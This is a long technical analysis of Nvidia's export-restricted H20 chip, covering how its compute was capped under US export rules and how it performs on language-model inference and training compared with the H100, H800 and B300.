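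Nvidia could instead have kept the tensor cores at full speed and switched off more blocks. Each block would then have added about 120 to the TPP, so a chip with 20 blocks would have come to 2,399. But that chip would have had only 15 percent of the H100's ordinary arithmetic, registers and block-level caches, and it probably could not have requested data fast enough to use all of its memory bandwidth. Slowing the tensor cores reduced the TPP while leaving the rest of each block mostly intact.

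The exception is 64-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA cut further than the chip test required. NVIDIA lists 67 TFLOP/s for 64-bit tensor operations on the H200, which has the same compute as the H100. At that rate per block, the H20 would reach about 40 TFLOP/s, for a TPP of more than 2,500 (40 × 64). Cutting the rate by a tenth would have been enough to pass the test. As with the H800, NVIDIA probably went down to 1 TFLOP/s because of the separate rule on supercomputers.

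### Benchmarks that miss the second cut

The Geekbench entry also led to a misleading estimate of the H20's speed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, compared the H20's score of 248,992 with 352,212 for a 132-block H100. But the test runs general graphics-card tasks through OpenCL, a programming standard for many kinds of processor, and does not measure peak tensor speed, so the scores mostly don't reflect the cut that matters most for AI. The score fell by a smaller percentage than the number of blocks, which suggests that some of the test depends on other parts of the chip.

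Data-sheet comparisons can also mislead. Tom's Hardware describes the H20 as 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. The lower number comes from a 16-bit figure of 495 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is half the correct value of 989. With the correct value, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's peak compute at both 8 and 16 bits. This ratio applies only to tasks limited by compute.

### How makers cap a chip, and how permanent the caps are

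According to the research group Epoch AI, a die's speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run and how well the chip supplies them with data. A maker can restrict any of the three, and some restrictions are easier to undo than others.

| Method | Who could undo it | Use on the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off blocks with fuses | In practice nobody, once the chip has left the factory | 78 blocks active; fuses are inferred |
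| Lowering the rate at which blocks start matrix operations | Nobody if fuses set the rate; possibly others if firmware does | Quarter rate follows from the specifications; mechanism unknown |
| Limiting clock speed or power | The operator, up to a maximum set by the maker | Clock unchanged; rated power is 400 watts, against 700 for the H100 |
| Limiting certain tasks in firmware or drivers | The maker, or anyone who gets altered software to run | None known |
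| Disabling links or memory channels | Nobody if fuses do it | Not used; the H20 has more active memory channels than the H100 |

A fuse here is a tiny element on the die that the factory permanently changes after testing. When the chip starts, it reads the fuses and leaves the parts they mark turned off. Chipmakers also use fuses in ordinary products, because large dies often have faults. The H100, for example, is a GH100 die with 12 blocks turned off. Nvidia has not explained how it disabled 54 more on the H20, but it probably used fuses, the standard method.

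It is less clear how Nvidia limited the H20's tensor speed. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), each Hopper block has four tensor cores, one in each of its four sections. Nvidia probably made all four start operations less often, rather than switching three of them off. Either method would leave a quarter of the speed, but Hopper's main matrix instruction spreads its work over all four sections, and the H20 runs software written for that instruction. Nvidia had used this kind of limit before, on some gaming cards from 2020 that perform certain matrix operations at half the rate of workstation cards with the same die.

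It is not publicly known whether fuses or firmware enforce the lower rate. The rule gives Nvidia a reason to make that rate permanent because TPP depends on the chip's theoretical peak, although the bureau takes that peak from the maker's claims. If buyers could restore the full tensor speed, the chip's 78 blocks would have a TPP of about 9,400, nearly twice the level at which every chip needs a licence.

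Clock and power limits are too easy to change to work as export caps on their own. Wang and colleagues held an H20 at 900, 1,200 and 1,500 MHz with Nvidia's standard management tool. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compares H100s and H200s under a series of power caps, with 50 benchmark runs at each setting. A chipmaker that wanted to comply this way would have to stop operators from raising the maximum.

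Nvidia has seen a software cap fail. In February 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on later cards with improved limiters. The H20's missing blocks are much safer from this kind of failure if fuses disabled them, but its tensor rate has the same protection only if fuses control it too.

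### What Nvidia kept or raised

Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 without designing anything new. The GH100 die has connections for six HBM stacks, and the standard server version of the H100 uses five. The H20 uses all six. Each stack holds 16 GB and delivers about 0.67 TB/s, which accounts for the whole difference in capacity and bandwidth.

| | H100 (server version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
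| HBM stacks | 5 | 6 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Active memory channels | 40 | 48 |
| Shared cache on the die | 50 MB | 60 MB |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

Nvidia had already used the larger memory system in the H100 NVL, another version of the H100. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* lists the NVL with the same 60 MB of cache and 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth, and with 132 active blocks.

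Nvidia can make an H20 from a die with up to 66 faulty blocks, whereas an H100 allows only 12. Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia probably had a stock of defective dies to use. However, the H20 needs every memory channel and all the shared cache, so a die with a fault in either might work as an H100 but not as an H20. Defective dies cannot have met all the demand, because Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s in 2025. An H20 made from a sound die costs Nvidia at least as much in silicon and memory as an H100, since it uses the same die and one more memory stack.

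With the link threshold gone, NVLink stayed at 900 GB/s, so eight H20s in a server can exchange data more than twice as fast as eight H800s. Bandwidth between servers depends on the server and its network cards. Zhang and colleagues list four 400-gigabit network cards for Ant Group's H20 servers and eight for its H800 servers, so each of its H20s has half the network bandwidth of each H800.

Nvidia later offered an H20 with 141 GB of memory, the same capacity as the H200. Nvidia rates the H200's memory at 4.8 TB/s, and an H20 with the same stacks running at the same speed would match that. The upgrade did not change the H20's TPP or performance density.

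The H20's ridge point is only 74 operations per byte at 8 bits, compared with about 590 for the H100. The export limits themselves push designs toward less compute relative to memory bandwidth. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best chip designs possible within the US limits. Their optimised designs were 27 percent faster than a restricted baseline chip in decode but only 4 percent faster in prefill, which depends mainly on the compute that the limits cap.

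More memory does not always make up for the missing compute. Wang and colleagues modelled 180 variations of the H20 serving 64 requests with an 8-billion-parameter model, changing the number of blocks, the cache and the number of HBM stacks. For chips with up to 102 blocks, going from six stacks to four lowered output by less than 2 percent. The H20's weakened tensor cores are too slow to use all the bandwidth, and a model this small leaves much of the memory unused, though larger models need more of it.

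The best-value chip in the search had 104 blocks, four memory stacks and a 10 MB cache. It would produce a third more output than the H20 at three quarters of the manufacturing cost. But 104 blocks at the H20's reduced tensor rate have a TPP of about 3,160, so Nvidia would have had to spread the chip over nearly 2,000 mm² of silicon to sell it in China without a licence or notice under the 2023 bands.

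## Running models on the H20: measured speed in prefill and decode

On the DeepSeek models that Chinese companies run at scale, H100 servers have produced three to four times as much output as H20 servers. In November 2023, Patel and colleagues called the H20 "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference" (running large language models). That is plausible for some work, even though the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's compute, because its memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher and memory bandwidth often limits decode speed.

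### When bandwidth makes up for compute

The H20's ridge point is 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte at 8 bits, compared with about 590 for the H100. The ratio of the H20's best possible speed to the H100's falls into three cases.

| Operations per byte (8-bit) | Limit on the H20 | Limit on the H100 | H20 speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 74 | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | 1.19 |
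| 74 to 590 | Compute | Memory bandwidth | 88 ÷ intensity |
| Above 590 | Compute | Compute | 0.15 |

In 8-bit arithmetic, the H20's reduced compute does not slow it down below 74 operations per byte of memory traffic. The H20 and H100 are equally fast at 88 operations per byte, and at 200 the H20 runs at only 44 percent of the H100's speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same results hold at half as many operations per byte.

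In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8,000-token conversations, the intensity of decode never rises much above 53, so in theory the H20 should decode faster than the H100 at any batch size. In prefill, the intensity is in the thousands, and the 4,000-token prompt takes at least 1.9 seconds on an H20, compared with at least 0.28 seconds on an H100.

### DeepSeek-R1 on H20 and H100 servers

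The most detailed public account of H20s in commercial use comes from Ant Group, which runs DeepSeek-R1, a model with the same 671-billion-parameter design as DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues put prefill and decode on separate servers. A prefill server splits every layer across its eight H20s and processes 16,500 input tokens per second with 4,096-token prompts. Decode runs on pairs of servers, where each of the 16 GPUs handles attention for its own users and holds a sixteenth of the experts.

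Ant Group sells three service levels, which differ in how long users may have to wait.

| Service level | Limit per output token | Users per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |

The slowest level gives the 5,700 output tokens per second per server that Ant Group reports as its main result.

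LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a similar system that runs DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s with the same open-source serving software, SGLang. Its main results, 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server, are for 2,000-token prompts, but it also includes tests with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, which are closer to Ant Group's.

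| Tokens per second per 8-GPU server | H20 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, main results | 16,500 | 52,300 | 3.2 |
| Prefill, both with prompts of about 4,000 tokens | 16,500 | 50,300 | 3.0 |
| Decode, main results | 5,700 | 22,300 | 3.9 |
| Decode, both at about 4,000 tokens with drafting | 5,700 | 17,400 | 3.0 |

In drafting, or multi-token prediction, the model guesses one or more further tokens and then checks them all in a single step. Ant Group used it in production, while the H100 team only simulated it by slowing down the attention calculation and assuming that 70 percent of the guesses were right.

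The last row is still the fairest comparison for decode. In the H100 team's main result, each GPU served 256 users, who waited about 100 milliseconds per token. That is too slow for any of Ant Group's service levels. In the simulated run, each GPU served 128 users, which works out to 59 milliseconds per token and would meet the Base limit.

The H100 system had looser prefill targets. Its users waited two to five seconds for the first token, while Ant Group allows one to two. But Ant Group published four months later and could use newer software. A later result suggests a similar gap. In December 2025, the open-source serving project vLLM reported 2,200 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek models on H200s, 3.1 times Ant Group's best figure. The H200 has the same compute as the H100 but faster memory.

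In prefill, the speed gap is only half of the 6.7-fold difference in peak compute because the H20s used more of their peak. Each token requires about 74 billion operations on the model's parameters. At the measured speeds, these operations used 52 percent of peak compute on the H20s and 24 percent on the H100s.

A slower chip spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data from other chips. In the 70-billion-parameter example, processing the 4,000-token prompt requires 40 milliseconds of NVLink traffic. Eight H100s finish the arithmetic in 35 milliseconds, so they have to wait for some of the data even if they compute during the transfers. Eight H20s take about 236 milliseconds, so the transfers could take place entirely while the chips are computing.

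The decode result is harder to explain. If memory bandwidth had set the pace, the H20s would have been slightly ahead.

### Why large batches make decode compute-limited

In Ant Group's tests, compute became the limit as the number of users grew. Going from 32 to 48 users per GPU raised output by only 6 percent. Drafting tests this more directly, because checking an extra token adds arithmetic but little memory traffic. With one user per GPU, going from two tokens per step to four raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second, so the H20 had spare compute. With 32 users, the same kind of change lowered output from 675 to 554. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the GPU was compute-bound at large batches.

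Much of the arithmetic comes from DeepSeek's attention, which has 128 heads that each compare the new token with all earlier ones differently. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own cached numbers and uses them once per new token. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) puts the arithmetic intensity of this at about 1 operation per byte. DeepSeek instead stores one compressed record per earlier token, with 512 numbers for content and 64 for position, and all 128 heads share it.

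Each head uses all 576 numbers to judge how relevant the earlier token is, and then the 512 content numbers again to retrieve information from it. For each earlier token in each layer, this gives:

- Operations: 2 × 128 × (576 + 512) = 278,528
- Bytes at 16 bits: 2 × 576 = 1,152
- Arithmetic intensity: 278,528 ÷ 1,152 ≈ 242 operations per byte

*GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) compares this figure with the 16-bit ridge points of about 295 for the H800, 37 for the H20 and 31 for the 141 GB H20. The intensity of DeepSeek's attention is just below the ridge point of the H800, which has the same compute and memory bandwidth as the H100. It is more than six times the H20's ridge point, so an H100 could run it up to 5.5 times as fast as an H20. Checking two tokens per step doubles the intensity to 484.

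Two other papers also report that this design shifts work from memory to compute. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) compares it with grouped-query attention, a common design in which groups of heads share cached numbers. DeepSeek's design needs 4.25 times the arithmetic of the eight-group version but reads 3.56 times less data, so it does about 15 times as much arithmetic per byte read. *AMLA* (2025) describes this kind of attention as typically compute-bound in decode, and more so with drafting.

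Each user has a separate cache, so adding users does not change the arithmetic intensity of attention. It does increase attention's share of each decode step, which consists mostly of reading parameters when there are few users.

A rough calculation for Ant Group's setup shows when computation, rather than memory bandwidth, limits speed. With about 4,900 earlier tokens per user, each new token requires 74 billion operations on parameters and 83 billion for attention. Liu calculates that each GPU in this layout must read 58.8 GB of parameters per step, and each user's cache adds about 0.34 GB. At peak 8-bit speed and full memory bandwidth, the minimum times are as follows.

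| Service level | Tokens checked per step, per GPU | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 36 | 19 ms | 16 ms |
| Pro | 64 | 34 ms | 17 ms |
| Base | 96 | 51 ms | 19 ms |

Actual steps take considerably longer because GPUs also exchange data and rarely reach their peak speeds. The minimum times for arithmetic and memory traffic are close at the Max level, but at the Base level the minimum for arithmetic is almost three times as long.

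These results conflict with Liu's view that decode "at realistic batch sizes" stays below the H20's ridge point. Liu's main example has 64 users on 16 H20s, with every layer split across all 16. The whole decode step has an intensity of only 11, although attention by itself may be compute-limited. In this layout, every GPU must store every user's cache, so memory runs out at about 70 users, long before compute becomes the limit.

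Ant Group's layout stores each user's cache on only one GPU, and Liu calculates that it has room for 644 users with 8,000-token contexts. By Liu's figures, reading the parameters takes 14.7 milliseconds per step, and each user adds 0.047 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.009 milliseconds of cache reads. Arithmetic therefore takes longer than memory reads above about 390 users, or 24 per GPU. With two tokens per step, the threshold is about 11 users per GPU. Liu's conclusion holds for the first layout and for lightly loaded servers, but not for Ant Group's 32 or 48 users per GPU.

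Newer models may suit the H20 better. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) examines models whose attention reads only part of the cache or replaces it with something smaller, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. It puts every decode stage well below the GPU's ridge point. But the H20's ridge point is an eighth of the H100's, so a stage well below the ridge point of an uncapped chip could still be above the H20's.

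### Splitting the heads between chips

Dividing the heads among eight GPUs should bring DeepSeek's attention back under the H20's ridge point, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Each GPU then handles 16 heads but still reads the full record for every earlier token, so the arithmetic intensity falls to 242 ÷ 8 ≈ 30 operations per byte. The 141 GB H20, with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, should then be 43 percent faster than an H800.

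Meng and Pan measured the attention calculation on both chips for 128 users, each with 8,192 earlier tokens. For cases that split the work across GPUs, they ran one GPU's share on a single GPU and left out communication between GPUs.

| Attention design | New tokens per user | H800, tokens per second | 141 GB H20, tokens per second | H20 relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's, all heads on one GPU | 1 | 261,000 | 47,000 | 0.18 |
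| DeepSeek's, heads split eight ways | 1 | 313,000 | 95,000 | 0.31 |
| Grouped-query, all heads on one GPU | 1 | 75,000 | 101,000 | 1.35 |
| Grouped-query, heads split eight ways | 1 | 558,000 | 742,000 | 1.33 |
| Grouped-query, heads split eight ways | 2 | 1,106,000 | 1,045,000 | 0.94 |

Splitting the attention heads of DeepSeek's design across GPUs helped the H20 much less than the ridge point predicts. The likely reason is that, according to Zhang and colleagues, the main matrix instruction on Hopper chips always processes 64 rows at a time. A GPU with 16 heads fills only 16 of those rows, but the tensor cores take as long as they would if all 64 were filled.

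The measurements fit this explanation. The H20's speed doubled when Meng and Pan reduced the heads per GPU from 128 to 64, then stayed at about 95,000 with 32 and 16 heads. A full block of 64 rows has an intensity of 121, which is below the H800's ridge point but far above the H20's. The empty rows therefore barely slow the H800, but they take away most of the H20's potential speed.

Software can reduce this waste by swapping the two matrices, so that the fixed size of 64 applies to a dimension large enough to fill it. Ant Group did this for the experts and gained about 8 percent with two or four users per GPU, but only about 2 percent with larger batches.

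Another option is to change the model. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1's attention to a grouped-query form without retraining and ran it on eight 141 GB H20s. Output rose by 22 to 35 percent with the same number of users. The converted model scored almost the same on eight standard tests but became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A small model that barely uses the extra memory

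In November 2026 modelling by Wang and colleagues, an H20 running Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2 percent of its output without two of its six memory stacks. The workload was 64 requests, each with 2,048 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The 64-row instruction may also explain the small loss.

During decode, padding can make Llama-3.1-8B's attention limited by compute on the H20 rather than by memory bandwidth. The model uses grouped-query attention with four query heads per group, so attention needs only about 4 operations per byte read. But if those four heads occupy a block of 64 rows, the tensor cores do 16 times as much arithmetic as needed. This raises the effective intensity to 64 operations per byte, well above the H20's 16-bit ridge point of 37, where the limit shifts from bandwidth to compute.

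The attention test in which Wang and colleagues found the tensor cores to be the bottleneck supports this. It had 16 users with 8,192 earlier tokens each. On an H20, reading the cache takes at least 134 microseconds. At peak speed, the useful arithmetic takes about 15 microseconds, but including the empty rows raises that to 232. The measured time was 359 microseconds, or 319 after Wang and colleagues spread the work more evenly over the chip. An H100 would need at least 160 microseconds to read the cache but only 35 for the arithmetic, including the empty rows, so it could well be faster here despite its lower bandwidth.

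The model's predictions for chips with more processor blocks follow the same pattern. With 64 users and eight groups of heads, attention consists of 512 pieces of work. A chip with 102 blocks needs six rounds to finish them, while one with 104 needs five and has a predicted output 12 percent higher. Going from 126 blocks to 128 cuts the rounds from five to four and raises predicted output by 20 percent.

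Wang and colleagues checked their model by restricting a real H20 to between 8 and 72 blocks, and the model predicted total running time to within 3 percent. They could not check the effect of fewer memory stacks in the same way. The parameters and caches in this example need only about 50 GB, which four stacks can hold.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: one user, long prompts and many users

The H20 comes much closer to uncapped chips when it serves one user at a time. In August 2026, Ant Group engineers and the SGLang community published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*. Eight 141 GB H20s produced up to 271 tokens per second for a single user. The corresponding figure for the B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is 383.7, or 1.42 times as much. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's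 memory bandwidth and about 45.6 times its peak compute, though the compute ratio compares 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H20.

With one user, the main limit may be the delay in starting exchanges between chips, rather than compute or bandwidth. For a smaller DeepSeek model on 16 H20s, Liu calculates that reading the parameters takes 0.6 milliseconds per token, while starting the 122 exchanges between chips takes 4.0 milliseconds. These delays depend mostly on software, and a faster chip shortens them only a little.

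Drafting accounts for much of the H20's speed as well. On two servers, it raised the single-user rate from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. The B300 figure comes from a separate report, so the ratio of 1.42 also reflects differences in software. The ratio gives little indication of how many users each chip can serve.

The 271 tokens per second also depended on the larger memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 800 GB, which is too much for eight standard H20s (768 GB in total) but fits on eight of the 141 GB version (1,128 GB). The H20 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so the engineers stored the experts at 4 bits and did the calculations at 8 bits.

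For prefill, which needs little lasting storage, they used the cheaper-to-equip 96 GB version and made up for its low compute by adding servers.

| Prompt length | Time to first token, two servers | Time to first token, four servers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.0 s | 5.9 s |
| 256,000 tokens | 15.5 s | 10.3 s |
| 1 million tokens | 79.2 s | 43.7 s |

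Each server holds some of the model's layers, and together the servers form a pipeline. Short prompts do not provide enough work to fill a pipeline of four servers, so two servers process them faster than four. Even with 32 GPUs, a user with a million-token prompt waits 43.7 seconds for the first word of the answer.

Inside each server, the engineers split every expert across all eight GPUs. This causes more traffic between GPUs than keeping experts whole, but it gives each GPU an equal share of the work. The extra traffic matters less than it would on an H800 because the H20 has faster NVLink and much less computing power to keep supplied with data.

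Long contexts slow V4-Pro's decode surprisingly little because the model compresses its cache. In a test on 32 H20s with 141 GB of memory each, every GPU serving one user produced 75 tokens per second with a 4,000-token prompt and 67 with a million-token prompt. With four users per GPU, each GPU produced 236 and 177 tokens per second, respectively. A single server could hold only one conversation of a million tokens, while the 32 GPUs together held 128.

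Output again grew more slowly as batches became larger. On 16 GPUs with 4,000-token prompts, each GPU produced 77 tokens per second for one user, 584 for 16 users and 760 for 32. Going from 16 to 32 users raised output by only 30 percent.

### Pairing H20s with other chips

Operators can also give the H20 only the work that suits it. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes a ByteDance system that splits each layer of a mixture-of-experts model between two kinds of GPU during decode. H20s store the key-value caches and compute attention, while L40S cards run the experts. The L40S is an Nvidia data-centre card with cheap graphics memory and no NVLink.

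| | H20 | L40S |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to Nvidia's L20 | 1.85 | 1.08 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 48 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Dense TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 148 | 362 |
| Bandwidth per unit of price | 2,214 GB/s | 800 GB/s |
| TFLOP/s per unit of price | 80 | 335 |

For the same money, the H20 provides almost three times the bandwidth of the L40S, while the L40S provides more than four times the compute of the H20. But the L40S needs large batches to use that compute. At 16 bits, an expert's arithmetic intensity equals the number of tokens it receives per step. The H20 reaches its ridge point at about 37 tokens per expert, and the L40S at about 420. If each token uses two of eight experts, the L40S cards need a batch of almost 1,700 tokens, so several groups of H20s have to supply it together.

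Each token passes back and forth between the two kinds of GPU in every layer. ByteDance keeps both kinds busy by dividing users' requests into at least three groups, so that one can be on the attention GPUs and another on the expert GPUs while the third is in transit. If transfers take more than half as long as the calculations, the system needs at least four groups.

Zhu and colleagues tested models of 132 to 317 billion parameters on requests from ByteDance's own services, with a limit of 150 milliseconds per token. Per unit of hardware cost, the mixed system produced up to 3.24 times as much output as H20s running vLLM and up to 1.86 times as much as H20s running Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Part of this gain comes from the system's software, which was up to 1.9 times as fast as TensorRT-LLM on a cluster with only one type of GPU.

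The approach also relies on attention being memory-limited, as it is meant to be in the grouped-query models that ByteDance tested, so it would suit DeepSeek's design less well. The L40S delivers 362 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 5,792, above the licence threshold of 4,800, so a Chinese company would have to use cards it already owned, place the system abroad or find another source of cheap compute.

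### When the H20 is 20 percent faster

The claim that the H20 is over 20 percent faster can be true of decode when memory bandwidth is the limit. That requires a model with ordinary or grouped-query attention, software that does not waste the tensor cores on empty rows, and little or no drafting. Meng and Pan's grouped-query tests met these conditions, and the 141 GB H20 was 33 to 35 percent faster than the H800, but they timed only attention, not a complete model.

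The original H20's bandwidth alone gives it a 19 percent lead over the H100, so any larger lead has to come from its extra memory. Suppose an operator runs the 70-billion-parameter model on one chip with 8,000-token conversations. After storing the parameters, an H100 has room for three conversations and an H20 for nine. Both chips take about 23 milliseconds to read the parameters and conversations once, which produces one token per conversation, so the H20 could produce three times as many tokens. With two chips, the H100s can hold 34 conversations and the H20s 46, which reduces the H20's lead to 35 percent.

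These figures leave out prefill, which can easily cancel the gain. For a single user with a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 takes 1.6 seconds longer than the H100 to process the prompt, then saves 3.4 milliseconds on each token of the answer, so it catches up after about 470 tokens. With three users at once, it needs about 1,350 tokens per answer, because the prompt arithmetic grows with each user but the time saved on reading parameters does not. The H20 therefore does best with short prompts and long answers, as in the rollout stage of reinforcement learning, or when other chips handle the prefill.

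## Training on the H20: pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining suits the H20 worst of all the main AI workloads. It consists mostly of the large matrix multiplications that Nvidia slowed down, and an H20 probably does only 30 to 40 percent as much pretraining as an H800. Reinforcement learning is a better fit because the model has to generate long answers before learning from them. In published tests of this stage with long answers, an H20 produced 40 to 95 percent as much text as an H800, for about a third of the rental price.

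### Why weaker chips waste less of their compute

Jin and colleagues trained Mistral's mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8×7B on 32 H20s, 32 A100s and 32 H800s. Each time, they ran four copies of the model on eight GPUs each. Model FLOP utilisation fell as the chips' peak compute rose, so it was highest on the H20 and lowest on the H800.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to memory. A mixture-of-experts model spends time choosing experts for each token, sorting the tokens by expert and collecting the results. These steps move a lot of data but need little arithmetic, so faster tensor cores do not speed them up. Matrix multiplication also falls further below its peak on a faster chip, because the tensor cores wait more often for numbers from memory. The H20 also benefits from NVLink. The chip's ratio of compute time to communication time is 15 times the H800's, so it can overlap nearly all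 the traffic inside a server with its calculations.

Higher utilisation makes up for only part of the missing compute. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds on an H800, and the arithmetic would take 40 of those at peak speed. The other 60 go to memory-limited operations and waiting for data, so utilisation is 40 percent. On an H20 the arithmetic takes 267 milliseconds. If the other work still takes 60, the step lasts 327 milliseconds and utilisation is 82 percent. If the H20 could overlap all of the other work with the arithmetic, the step would last 267 milliseconds. In this example the H20 is 2.7 to 3.3 times slower than the H800, compared with a 6.7-fold gap in peak compute.

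### Useful operations per second

*Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025), a study of how to schedule work across GPUs, gives utilisation figures for a 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 H20s. The model is dense, so every token uses all the parameters. Utilisation ranged from 59 to 93 percent, depending on how the engineers divided the model. It was highest when they split each layer across two GPUs and arranged the layers in eight pipeline stages. It fell to 59 to 74 percent when they split each layer across all eight GPUs in a server, even with full-speed NVLink.

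The published figure of 93 percent of peak is probably too high. The best configuration processed 2.74 sequences per second, each 8,192 tokens long, or about 1,400 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per parameter for each token, plus the attention arithmetic the model needs, each chip ran at about 112 TFLOP/s, or 76 percent of peak. The published figure seems to include more operations per token, probably the half of the attention arithmetic that the model discards.

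Very fast chips can do far more work even at much lower utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent utilisation for pretraining on Nvidia's B300. The table converts these percentages into useful operations.

| Chip and model | Peak TFLOP/s at 16 bits | Utilisation | Useful TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 12.1-billion-parameter dense model | 148 | 76% | 112 |
| H20, theoretical limit | 148 | 100% | 148 |
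| H800, ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model, 240 chips | 989 | 32.5% | 321 |
| H800, the same model, 1,440 chips | 989 | 27.9% | 276 |
| B300, Beam | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

These runs used different models and software, and the comparison favors the H20 because a small dense model is easier to train efficiently than a large mixture-of-experts model. But the H20's theoretical limit holds for any model at this precision. Even at that limit, an H20 would do only about half as much computation as each of ByteDance's H800s did in practice, and less than a third as much as each of the B300s.

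### The cost of using more chips

A company could try to make up for slow chips by using more of them. It would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak compute of one H800, and about three to match the compute an H800 delivers in practice. These ratios don't include the efficiency lost in a larger cluster.

One problem is the batch, the set of text sequences that the model processes before each update. In a simple pipeline with p stages, where m sequences pass through one after another, the GPUs are idle for this share of the time while the pipeline fills and empties:

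Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

ByteDance's 15-stage pipelines had 360 sequences each on 240 H800s and 60 each on 1,440. The formula gives idle shares of 4 and 19 percent, so it predicts that utilisation is 16 percent lower on the larger cluster, close to the 14 percent drop that Jin and colleagues measured.

Suppose a company wants to match those 1,440 H800s with H20s, and each H20 reaches 80 percent of its peak whenever it has work.

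| | 1,440 H800s | H20s, same batch | H20s, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 1,440 | about 7,350 | about 4,140 |
| Sequences per batch | 720 | 720 | about 2,070 |
| Sequences per pipeline | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| Idle share | 19% | 54% | 19% |

If the company keeps the batch the same, it needs five times as many chips, and they are idle more than half the time. Enlarging the batch reduces that to about three times as many chips, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less per token, so the run may need more text to reach the same quality. The H20's extra memory helps a little, since the model would fit into 13 stages instead of 15. Engineers can also use better schedules than this simple one.

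If H20s fail as often as H800s, a cluster with three times as many chips will also have three times as many failures, and one failed chip can stop the whole run. In the Beam project, the slow period after each restart lowered average utilisation from 21 to 18 percent, reducing output by about a seventh.

The network also has to grow. When copies of the model sum their gradients in a ring, each copy sends about the same amount of data no matter how many copies there are. But adding copies increases the total traffic, the number of switches and cables, and the total fixed delay around the ring.

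There is little public evidence that H20s have been used in real pretraining runs. ByteDance's test used 32 of them and the dense-model test used 16, but both were benchmarks that didn't produce a released model. Jin and colleagues also describe a production run that lasted months on more than 10,000 GPUs, but they don't name the type of GPU. Some companies may have pretrained models on H20s without saying so, but the chip's low computing speed is a good reason to use stronger chips if they have any.

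### Why reinforcement learning is different

Reinforcement learning improves a pretrained model. Each step begins with the rollout, in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, often several per prompt. A program or another model scores the answers. The training stage then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The rollout takes up most of the time when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RhymeRL, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, and reports timings for 32-billion-parameter models. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the rollout took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent. Answers tend to get longer as the model learns to reason. In one run, the average length grew from 1,000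 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

Yet the rollout needs about a third as much arithmetic as the training stage, two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. In the mathematics run, the GPUs therefore did useful arithmetic at least 30 times faster during training than during the rollout.

Memory bandwidth explains part of this gap, because the rollout is mostly decode. Uneven answer lengths explain much of the rest. The training stage can't start until the longest answer is finished, and He and colleagues found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the rollout. Extra compute does little to shorten this wait, because once only a few answers remain, speed depends on memory bandwidth and fixed delays. The H20 comes closest to matching the performance of uncapped chips in these conditions.

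RhymeRL's remedy could reduce the H20's advantage. Training repeats each prompt 50 to 100 times over a full run, and between 75 and 95 percent of the tokens in an answer can be reused from the previous round. RhymeRL uses the old answer as a draft, and the model checks many of its tokens at once. With this method and better scheduling, RhymeRL ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing systems. Checking drafts adds almost no time when few answers remain, but Ant Group found that it can slow an H20 down when batches are large.

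### Rollouts on H20s, training on H800s

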